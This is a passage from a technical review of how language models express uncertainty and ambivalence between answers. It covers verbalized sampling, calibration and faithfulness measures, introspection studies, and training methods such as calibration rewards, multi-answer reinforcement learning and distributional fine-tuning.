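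A model that can run code could get the number from a program, but the draws can still be biased. Gemini models wrote correct Python code for a random draw, yet the results were heavily skewed, probably because each call started a fresh copy of Python with the same seed, the value that determines a random number generator's output. When the prompt told the models to set the seed from the current time, Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and drew correctly, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes skipped this step. When a model was asked to make up its own seed, the draws were biased again because it chose some seeds more often than others.

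A model with a properly seeded tool can draw from any simple distribution that someone specifies. When a diagnosis is ambivalent, nobody has specified a distribution, so the model would first have to provide one, such as 60% appendicitis and 40% kidney stone. The draws would be only as accurate as those probabilities.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose against mode collapse, prompts the model for such numbers, typically by requesting five responses to a question, each with its probability. A program can then draw one response from the list, or the user can read them all. In one example, a model wrote five jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to 0.47, and the remaining probability presumably belongs to jokes that the model didn't list. To draw one of the five, a program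 has to scale the numbers up so that they total 1, and the joke with a stated probability of 0.15 would then appear about 32% of the time.

The method increases variety. Zhang and colleagues scored variety from 0 to 100 by comparing the meanings of replies. They also tried asking for several answers without probabilities.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
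| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, particularly for jokes. A separate test on poems used Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for ordinary prompts.

The method also works for questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state." Across 100 replies to each of 40 questions, ordinary prompts produced an average of 10% of the correct answers, prompts for a plain list produced 64%, and prompts for a list with probabilities produced 67%. With ordinary prompts, 100% of replies were correct, compared with 96% for either kind of list.

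For these results, Zhang and colleagues counted only which answers appeared and how often, so they didn't test the stated probabilities. They did test them for US states, by averaging the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave to the 50 states over ten trials. They then compared the averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The match was close, with a KL divergence of 0.12. They conclude that the prompt can approximate the distribution a model learned in pretraining, before post-training narrowed its answers.

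A simpler explanation is that the model gave higher numbers to larger and more famous states. Texts mention these states more often, so the numbers would match RedPajama fairly well even if they had nothing to do with the model's base model. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for Claude's training data, and the researchers did not compare the numbers with the output of Claude's own base model. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the evaluation of verbalized sampling mainly measures variety, and that the checks on the probabilities used state names, countries and programming languages. Fame could produce a similar match for all of these.

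Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If a model always gives its most likely reply to a prompt, a request for one answer produces the same answer every time, and a plain list can at best represent equal weights. A list with probabilities can represent any weights, including the base model's. This proves that a list in this format can give the right probabilities, but not that a model will write them.

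A direct test would need an open model with a published base checkpoint. Researchers could ask the base model the same question 1,000 times, ask the tuned model for the probability of each answer, and calculate the total variation distance between the two distributions. The Tulu 3 experiment had suitable checkpoints but compared only the overall variety of poems.

In simulated conversations about giving to charity, drawing responses according to their stated probabilities had no obvious benefit over drawing them with equal chances. Zhang and colleagues compared simulated donation amounts with real ones, using a measure that is 0 for a perfect match. Ordinary prompts scored 0.390, drawing from a list by stated probability scored 0.246, and drawing with equal chances scored 0.198. The comparison isn't exact, because in the equal-chances version the model also decided how many responses to list.

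Giving each listed answer an equal chance would be a bad way to choose a diagnosis. A model that assigns appendicitis a 99% probability will still name four other conditions if prompted for five, so a varied list is not evidence of ambivalence. If a program picked from that list with equal chances, 80% of its replies would name a condition that the model had rated very unlikely.

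## Whether stated uncertainty matches the model's own spread of answers

Suppose a model's reply gives appendicitis a 60% chance and a kidney stone 40%. The reply is calibrated if diagnoses the model rates 60% likely are right about 60% of the time. It is faithful if the model, when asked repeatedly for a single diagnosis of the same case, names appendicitis about 60% of the time.

A model can pass either test, calibration or faithfulness, and fail the other. For example, if 90% of patients with a certain description have appendicitis and the rest have a stone, a model might name appendicitis in 60% of its replies, saying it is 90% sure, and a stone in the other 40%, saying it is 10% sure. Both numbers are perfectly calibrated, but the 90% is 30 points higher than the share of replies that name appendicitis. If the model stated a 60/40 split instead, it would be faithful but badly calibrated.

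The two standards can't give such different results if the model states the same confidence whichever diagnosis it names. A model that splits its replies 60/40 between incompatible answers is right in at most 60% of them, so it must be overconfident if it says "90% sure" in every reply.

Calibration applies to a group of answers, and measuring it takes many questions with known answers. Researchers can measure faithfulness on a single question, even one that nobody can answer, because they only need more samples of the model's answers.

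### Scoring a summary by filling in blanks

Faithfulness is easy to calculate on a multiple-choice test, where both the statement and the samples reduce to a few percentages. It is harder to compare a sentence such as "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille" with dozens of freely worded replies. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, start from the idea that a good summary should be as useful for predicting the model's next answer as a large sample of its earlier answers. In symbols,

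p(B | A_1, …, A_N) = p(B | S)

where A_1 to A_N are the sampled answers, S is the summary and B is a further answer to the same question. They prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to a fill-in-the-blank test on the words of B.

The test hides one word in a fresh answer from the model. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predicts the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The SelfReflect score, where lower is better, is the distance between the two predictions, averaged over the important words in 50 fresh answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset.

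Their illustration asks for the first prime minister of Australia, Edmund Barton, and hides the surname. The judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after the summary, and 78% and 18% after the samples. If any two different words count as equally far apart, the distance is the total variation distance, which is about 0.1 here. ("Edmund Deakin" is a blend, since the second prime minister was Alfred Deakin.)

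The researchers first flatten the judge's predictions with a temperature of 5, because the judge tends to put too much weight on one word. With only two candidate words, this shrinks the distance between a 90/10 and a 60/40 prediction from 0.30 to 0.09. As they acknowledge, a score therefore means little unless it is compared with others.

To validate the SelfReflect score, researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good and bad summaries of sampled answers to 3,000 questions. SelfReflect scored the good summary better in 99% of pairs when the bad one contained altered facts, and in 93% when the bad one only left out some possibilities and details. When a language model rated the summaries directly, the corresponding figures were 98% and 47%. SelfReflect was also sensitive to the relative likelihood of the options, scoring a summary with percentages better than one that joined the same options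 with "or" in 80% of pairs.

Human raters mostly agreed with the score. On 200 trivia questions with five raters each, the score's agreement with the majority was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual raters was 0.72. On multiple-choice questions, where the true distance is known, the score's rank correlation with that distance was 0.65 for single questions and 1.00 for averages over a whole dataset. The score is therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for judging one reply.

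### Summaries with and without samples

Kirchhof and colleagues used the score to test whether 20 models could summarize their own answer distributions. They asked the models to list all the possible answers, either directly or after reasoning about them. For comparison, they scored each model's greedy answer and a summary the model wrote after reading its own sampled answers. The table shows the scores for five of the models, in thousandths.

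| Model | Greedy answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ-32B | 96 | not tested | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93 | not tested | 96 | 85 |

Without samples to read, no model improved on its greedy answer by more than 2 thousandths, and most did worse, including all four reasoning models (QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B among them). With 20 samples to read, 19 of the 20 models improved on the greedy answer. Qwen2.5-72B's summaries were about as good as those people wrote from the same kind of samples. For the 16 models without built-in reasoning, the procedure averaged 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 for a greedy answer.

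The greedy answer is hard to improve on, partly because Qwen2.5-72B gave the same answer every time to half the questions, and for those the greedy answer is already the best summary. The score depends on details as well as answers, so a summary loses points if it omits that Barton took office in 1901. Some of the failure could therefore come from missing details rather than a poor account of how the answers were split.

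In a separate check on Qwen2.5-72B, Kirchhof and colleagues classified both the sampled answers and the summary after reasoning by whether they contained one answer or several.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples all agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

The model's summary offered several answers for 67% of the questions on which its samples agreed and 85% of those on which they differed. The samples differed on 46% of all questions, compared with 52% of those where the summary offered several answers and 28% of those where it offered one. A summary with one answer is therefore more informative about whether the samples differ.

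A list can still help a reader find the right answer even if it misrepresents how the model would have answered. By another model's judgment, the summary after reasoning included the correct answer for 74% of questions, compared with 71% for the greedy answer and 76% for the summary of samples.

The researchers also fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 summaries written from samples. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones, which suggests it memorized the summaries. These experiments cover only open models, so newer commercial models may do better. But the success with samples isn't evidence of self-knowledge in any model, because a model that summarizes 20 of its own answers could do the same with another model's.

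### What a single number leaves out

Most systems report much less than a summary of their sampled answers. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, reviewed 53 publications on verbalized uncertainty and found that most used only numbers. They distinguish between communicating an estimate that came from another method, such as sampling, and having the model produce the estimate and communicate it in the same reply. A summary of samples is an example of the first, and a model's direct answer to "How sure are you?" is an example of the second.

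Even an accurate confidence number doesn't show how likely the model finds each alternative. A model that is 60% sure of appendicitis could give the other 40% to a kidney stone, or 2% to each of twenty other conditions.

A number can also imply more precision than the model has. Ulmer and colleagues describe research on how people read multiples of five as approximations but a number like 52% as exact. Words can be too vague. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%, and they read it as more likely when it describes a more serious medical condition. "Possible appendicitis" might therefore sound more likely than "possible indigestion" even if the model gave both the same probability.

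Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Subject and conversational context strongly affected the results. Words that strengthen or weaken a claim matched correctness perfectly in some cases and were misleading in others.

### Stated confidence and agreement between replies

Wang and Zhang compared ways to get a model to state its confidence. The model can give one answer with a confidence, or two candidates with a confidence each. It can also give a full distribution, in which the probabilities of several answers and "none of the above" add up to 100%, or use hedging words, which the researchers convert to numbers.

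They tried each format with one reply and with five. With five replies, they grouped the answers by meaning, averaged the confidences in each group and chose the answer with the highest average. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

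| Format | Ranking, one reply | Ranking, five replies | Calibration error, one reply | Calibration error, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with confidence | 0.722 | 0.808 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Two candidates | 0.746 | 0.820 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Full distribution | 0.771 | 0.825 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Hedging words | 0.698 | 0.790 | 25.4 | 14.6 |

The best method that uses only agreement between five replies scored 0.783, so a single reply that states a full distribution ranks answers about as well with less compute. Asking for the full distribution several times works better than either method.

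The format matters most on hard questions. Qwen3-4B answered about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its calibration error was 64 points when it gave a single answer with a confidence. Giving a full distribution reduced the error to 20 points, and averaging over five replies reduced it to 8. Wang and Zhang suggest that "none of the above" helps because the model can assign its remaining probability to that option.

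Averaging over repeated replies can also make a model's confidence less accurate. On CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the questions correctly, and the confidence it stated in a single reply was off by 1 point. Averaging over five replies raised the error to 11 points, probably because a few inconsistent replies lowered the confidence below the accuracy.

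Another method they tested, DiNCo, detects contradictions that can't be seen from the confidence in one answer alone. Suppose a model rates appendicitis at 90% and a kidney stone at 80%, although it treats them as mutually exclusive. DiNCo divides the confidence in the leading answer by the total, so 90% becomes 0.9/1.7 = 53%. It then averages this with the agreement between sampled replies. DiNCo's ranking score was 0.817, with a calibration error of 12.7 points.

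All these scores compare confidence with correctness, so none of them tests faithfulness. Combining stated confidence with repeated answers may help because the stated confidence contains information that the spread of answers lacks. Some of the benefit could instead come from reducing noise, since five replies give only a rough estimate of the spread.

### When agreement means little

Faithfulness is judged against the model's own replies, which is a problem if post-training has collapsed them toward one answer. Suppose the evidence supports two diagnoses 60/40 and the base model's replies split the same way, but post-training shifts the split to 99/1. The model would then pass the faithfulness test by saying it was 99% sure, which is badly overconfident, and fail it by stating the 60% that the evidence supports.

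*Position* makes this point more broadly, arguing that most current methods measure how consistent a model's replies are with each other and therefore miss confident errors that the model repeats every time. Sampling can reveal a split between answers only if the split is still present in the answer distribution after training.

Kirchhof and colleagues chose to measure faithfulness to the model's own distribution rather than to the truth. They expect the two to converge as larger models approximate their training data better. That argument is more convincing for base models. The share of questions that a model answered the same way every time rose from 26% for Gemma 3 1B to 71% for Gemma 3 27B. Either greater knowledge or stronger collapse would produce this pattern, and the figures don't distinguish between them.

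OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters with how often those letters were correct. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after it. Sharpening the model's probabilities can cause such a change by itself. If a base model gives its preferred answers a probability of 60% and they are right 60% of the time, raising that probability to 88% without changing the answers creates a gap of 28 points.

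The GPT-4 comparison concerns token probabilities. A model whose token probabilities are too extreme may still state a reasonable confidence in words. In Wang and Zhang's tests, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence in a single answer was off by an average of 5 points on trivia, 12 on HotpotQA and 1 on CoQA. So post-trained models can state fairly well-calibrated confidences, at least on some kinds of question. But GPT-5-mini's base model is not public, so these figures don't show what post-training changed.

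When a question has more than one valid answer, a spread of answers is no longer a sign of error. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Certainty* that uncertainty scores which work well on unambiguous questions become nearly random on ambiguous ones. Goloburda and colleagues found a similar but smaller decline.

Suppose 60% of people who ask who won the championship mean football and 40% mean basketball. A model that splits its answers 60/40 matches the askers exactly and has an entropy of 0.97 bits. A model that always answers about football has zero entropy, but its total variation distance from the askers is 0.4. A score based on entropy would rate the football-only model as more reliable. That rating would be correct if everyone meant football.

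### Self-knowledge or a guess from the question

A model that states 60% confidence in an answer might be drawing on the split between answers in its own hidden state, or it might have learned that models tend to get questions of this kind right 60% of the time. Researchers call the first privileged access, because an observer who sees only the question lacks that information. An estimate based only on the kind of question could be well calibrated and still be unfaithful, since it would stay at 60% even if this model gave the same answer every time.

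Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private information in the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its hidden state at the end of the question. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting questions that were difficult for both models.

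The researchers therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For factual questions, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%, which grew in later layers. For mathematics, they had no advantage. This is good evidence that a model's hidden states contain some private information about what it knows. However, a trained probe extracted that information, so the result doesn't show that the model can report it.

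An experiment on conflicting beliefs comes closer to ambivalence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamines work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false claims, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured the relative strength of "Paris" and "Rome" across the layers and sorted the results into three levels. They then showed the model 30 examples and asked it to predict the level for new cases. Llama-3-70B was right in 46% of cases on one version of the task and 54% on the other.

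Singh and colleagues trained a probe that received only the input vectors for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them. It scored 50% and 55%. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe scored 57% and 50%, while the model scored 48% and 42%. This shows that a model could pass the test without access to the conflict. It doesn't prove that the models lack such access, because the probe learned from up to 450 examples instead of 30.

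Singh and colleagues also argue that private information is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its hidden states in all its computation, even for ordinary tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They would also require the model to represent something about those states, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a model can answer questions about what it knows through separate circuits that model its knowledge, without inspecting its current activations. Either mechanism would be enough for someone who only wants an accurate 60/40 report.

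Models have so far been poor at directly reporting changes to their internal computation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the computation of eight models in some trials, then asked each model for a report and its confidence in that report. Confidence predicted the report's accuracy better than chance in only two models, with ranking scores of 0.647 and 0.587. In the higher-scoring model, Qwen2.5-7B, the reports were right exactly when nothing had been changed, so only the confidences revealed anything about the changes, and they revealed only a little.

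Larger models may not do better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what twelve models said about their own behavior with a baseline built from the behavior of other models. It calls the self-descriptions generic and finds that they don't improve with capability. But the comparison covers how often models behave in certain ways, not how their answers to one question divide.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. As positive evidence, it cites Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. The model did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior. But the paper also cites Song and colleagues, who compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to the same sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better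 than other models' judgments did.

Researchers could adapt that comparison to ambivalence by asking two models to estimate how often one of them would answer appendicitis and how often a kidney stone. If that model's estimate is no closer to its sampled replies than the other model's, there is no reason to think it has special knowledge of its own uncertainty. Readers could still learn the split from a summary of the sampled replies.

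## Training methods that keep several answers

Developers can train a model to show a split between answers either across its replies or within each one. A model split 60/40 between appendicitis and a kidney stone can name appendicitis in about 60 of 100 replies and a kidney stone in the rest, or it can give both diagnoses in every reply and say how likely each is. Training for one can undermine the other, because a model that writes the same 60/40 statement every time gives replies that don't vary. The statement is usually more useful to a patient, who may read only one reply, while someone who wants simulated survey answers or many different ideas needs varied replies.

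### Why an honest probability can earn the highest reward

A reward for correct answers takes no account of how confident the model says it is. To include confidence, developers can use the Brier score, a penalty of (q − o)², where q is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

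The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the model's output q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model outputs the true probability, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain description have appendicitis. A model that outputs 100% for these patients has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, while one that outputs 60% has 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The second model does better on average but not for every patient, since for one who does have appendicitis its penalty is 0.16 and the first model's is 0.

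Used alone, the Brier penalty has a loophole, because a model can name an absurd diagnosis with 0% confidence and pay no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding the penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and the reward is

o − (q − o)²

When the stated confidence equals the answer's true probability p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.36 for appendicitis at 60%, 0.16 for a kidney stone at 40%, and 0 for the absurd diagnosis. Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

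Not every proper scoring rule works here. Under the log score, the penalty is −log of the probability given to what actually happened, which has no upper limit. Appendicitis at an honest 60% would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the absurd diagnosis at 0% would do better, with a score of 0. The same would happen whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The ideal RLCR model answers "appendicitis" for every patient with this description, with a stated confidence of 60%. Its answers no longer vary, as with a model rewarded only for correctness, so the probability appears only in the stated confidence. That confidence is calibrated but not faithful, because the model gives the same answer every time.

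Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. With a reward for correctness alone, the model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly and had a calibration error of 37 percentage points, the same error it would have if it claimed certainty every time. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the error was 46 points with the correctness-only reward and 21 with RLCR, which is still large.

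Most of the RLCR model's gain came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that it wrote before giving a number. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 9 points.

The stated confidences still have flaws. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to each question, averaged the confidence attached to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The total should not exceed 1 when the answers are mutually exclusive. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on other questions, so the model could be confident in contradictory answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that confidences trained in this way cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a more favorable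 result. It uses the RLCR reward, which multiplies out to 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Training with this reward made a model that had been confident in its wrong answers uncertain about them.

### Training a model to list its alternatives

A reply of "appendicitis, 60%" leaves out other plausible diagnoses, such as a kidney stone. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) therefore ask the model for every plausible answer with a probability, plus "None of the above" for open-ended questions. Their reward follows RLCR for the leading answer and is −1 if the probabilities do not add up to 1. After training on open-ended questions, Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 25 points when it stated one confidence, 15 when it listed two candidates and 9 when it gave a full distribution. Accuracy was about 34% in all three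 formats. However, the reward does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other answers, so "appendicitis 60%, kidney stone 40%" and "appendicitis 60%, hernia 40%" receive the same reward.

Multi-Answer RL, the method that Puri and colleagues developed, scores every answer on the list. The model writes K different answers after a single chain of reasoning. In the simpler version, the reward is the number of them that are correct. The other version also asks for a confidence in each answer and subtracts the average Brier penalty:

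Σ o_i − (1/K) Σ (q_i − o_i)²

A list with duplicate answers receives no reward. When a question has only one correct answer, a list whose confidences add up to more than 1 does not receive the separate reward for following the required format.

For the patients split 60/40, a list of both diagnoses always contains the right one, so it scores 1 before the penalty. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 have an average penalty of 0.24, for a total of 0.76, while confidences of 1 and 0 have a penalty of 0.40, for a total of 0.60. Leaving out the kidney stone would lower the score under this reward, whereas under the ordinary reward every reply that names it lowers the average score.

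When several answers can be correct, the confidence in each is the chance that it is one of the correct answers. Puri and colleagues used DDXPlus, a medical dataset whose reference answers are lists of conditions that plausibly fit the symptoms. A confidence of 0.40 in tuberculosis therefore means a 40% chance that tuberculosis is on the list, and the chance that the patient has it can be much lower.

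The reply that gave tuberculosis 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each would earn a reward of 0.82 if only tuberculosis were on the reference list, because the penalty would be (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.18. If all three were on the list, the reward would be 3 − 0.45 = 2.55, and confidences near 1 would have earned almost 3. The model's confidences add up to 1, as if only one condition could be correct, although the rules for this dataset did not require them to.

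In another example, a 61-year-old man is coughing up blood and has a fever and chest pain. A model trained with the ordinary reward diagnosed tuberculosis with 95% confidence. The Multi-Answer model gave three diagnoses: pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) at 45%, pneumonia at 35% and tuberculosis at 20%. The reference list has nine conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The three diagnoses are more informative than the single one, but the Multi-Answer model was most confident in the only one of them that counted as wrong.

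The table gives results for Qwen3-8B without the confidence reward. Every method produced three answers per question. The model trained on single answers either replied three times or, in the rows marked "prompt only", listed three answers in one reply.

| Dataset | Training | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of top answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answer | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
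| DDXPlus | Single answer, prompt only | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| DDXPlus | Multi-Answer RL | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotpotQA, passages removed | Single answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| HotpotQA, passages removed | Single answer, prompt only | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| HotpotQA, passages removed | Multi-Answer RL | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Single answer | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Single answer, prompt only | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
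| MBPP (short programs) | Multi-Answer RL | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

Puri and colleagues call the first column of results an average number of correct answers, but their formula divides by three, which would make it a share. For DDXPlus, an average number makes more sense. If 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct, the first one, which the model treats as the most likely, would very likely be correct more than 42% of the time.

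In the medical results, the lists contain more correct diagnoses and use 43% fewer tokens, but a reader who looks only at the first diagnosis does worse than with a single-answer model. The single-answer model showed the same drop to 0.42 when it was merely prompted for three answers, so the list format may be the cause. The reward also gives no extra credit for putting the right answer first.

The programming results are the most impressive in the table but have the least to do with ambivalence, because correct programs for the same task don't contradict each other. The count of different programs also includes some that use the same method. In the paper's example, two of the three "different" programs turn both numbers into text and compare the lengths.

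With the confidence reward, the calibration error for the top diagnosis on DDXPlus was 1 point, compared with 2 for single-answer RLCR and 34 for the ordinary reward. On MBPP it was 37 points, still poor but lower than the 53 for single-answer RLCR. On HotpotQA, listing answers raised the error from 13 points to 31. The lists contained the right answer for fewer than 30% of these questions, so the confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make them add up to 1, a tendency that training did not overcome and that the rule against totals above 1 does not correct.

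They also acknowledge that they tested only question answering, and that a model has to write the answers in a list one after another, whereas it can generate separate replies in parallel.

### Conditioning on a mode

Developers can keep answers varied across replies by correcting the reward, as inverse probability scaling does, or by giving the model a different cue for each kind of answer. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trains a model to associate each way of solving a problem with its own prefix, which serves as the cue, or trains a separate model for each way. It then divides the samples equally among them. This helps even if the original model is perfectly balanced. If a model is split 50/50 between two diagnoses, two ordinary replies differ only half the time, and with a 90/10 split they differ only 18% of the time. One reply under each cue always produces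 both diagnoses. However, the user no longer learns which answer the model favored.

The cues don't need to mean anything before training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called MoDA, which starts each prompt with one of six cues, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". During training, all six roles answer the same request, and a separate reward model scores the quality of each answer. An answer that meets a quality threshold also gets a bonus, which is larger the more its meaning differs from that of the most similar of the other five answers. The threshold is based on five replies that the original model gave to the same request.

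When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. On open-ended requests, the average distance between replies rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Without a role in the prompt, the trained model gives a single ordinary answer, and its average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Both the diversity and quality parts of the reward matter, because a version trained only for diversity gave useless answers when prompted with roles, and one trained only for quality was less varied than the original model with role prompts.

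MoDA rewards answers for differing from one another, regardless of the probability the original model gave them. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night", which suggests the roles learned to give different titles more than to cover the range of admired books. For a patient who almost certainly has appendicitis, such a reward would favor six different diagnoses as long as each passed the quality check. The paper warns about varied but misleading answers in medicine and law.

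### Annotating the training data

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to keep the variety that a model learned in pretraining. They separate the choice of what to write about, z, from the wording of the reply, y:

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

where x is the prompt. Post-training should improve Q, the way the model writes about a given subject, but it usually narrows R, the range of subjects, as well. To keep them apart, the researchers put short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" before each passage of the pretraining text, so the model learns to predict tags and then text that fits them. In supervised fine-tuning, each example also has tags, but the model receives no training signal for predicting them. The finished model writes its own tags before each reply, and a program can hide them from the user.

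In a test with stories, the researchers labeled features such as the setting and the main character's name and measured the entropy of the labels. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 in an ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with tags, so the method recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy on standard tests was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without. When the tagged model wrote a story without first writing tags, entropy fell to 7.01.

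A further experiment by Springer and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned models on sets of stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more varied data wrote more varied stories, but the variety of the data had much less effect on the tagged models.

The main drawback is that the tags must be included in pretraining. Adding them only during fine-tuning produced about as much variety as ordinary fine-tuning, so the method can't easily restore variety in an existing model. Extending it to diagnosis would require a tag for the diagnosis itself. Even then, the method would preserve how often similar texts mention appendicitis and kidney stones, which may differ from how often similar patients have them.

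### Fine-tuning on distributions

The most direct way to teach a distribution is to show the model many draws from it. If 60% of the examples answer A and 40% answer B, and the model gives A a probability q, the average loss in supervised fine-tuning is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. This is the log score, so ordinary fine-tuning already uses a proper scoring rule. It narrows a model's answers when the examples are narrow.

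In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built a training collection from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings by individual people, poems and random numbers. A training sequence usually has a description of the task followed by many examples in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. It has only the description when it predicts the first output, so its best prediction is the whole distribution of possible outputs. As it sees more outputs, it can narrow its prediction, for instance to the views of one person. In 20% of sequences the description is missing, and the model has to infer the task from the examples. Training starts from a base model and goes through the data once.

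Sorensen and colleagues tested three model families on seven datasets not used in training. They measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence averaged 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the usual instruction-tuned versions. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base models in 10 of 21 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in one. These figures exclude any probability on invalid answers, which was about half of the total for the base models and less than 10% after Spectrum Tuning.

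The method also increased variety on tasks that didn't require a particular distribution. When the prompt gave only a description, 100 replies contained an average of 37 different valid answers across 22 tasks with many valid answers, compared with 12 for the instruction-tuned models and 6 for the base models. The choice of training data also affected the results. The divergence was 0.111 when the researchers used the same procedure on a small set of tasks that mostly have one right answer, compared with 0.086 for an equal amount of their own data.

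The trained models perform about as well as base models on general tests and usually worse than instruction-tuned ones. They also often fail to meet specific requirements, such as a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one model may not be able to excel at both giving the best single answer and matching distributions.

It is also unclear how well such training generalizes to new questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, finds that it extends to unseen questions in the same domain, but that transfer between topics depends on how closely they are related. Jo also finds that models can lose creative ability. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned in standard ways often stay close to the average distribution of the training set. A model's answers can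 therefore appear to match people's because it learned how answers are usually distributed, even if it hasn't learned what divides people on a particular question.

### Does a trained list report the model's own split?

A model that learns to write "appendicitis 60%, kidney stone 40%" may be reporting alternatives it was already weighing, or it may have learned what a good list looks like for such patients. The rewards in RLCR and Multi-Answer RL are the same in either case, because they compare the reply only with the correct answers, not with the model's own samples.

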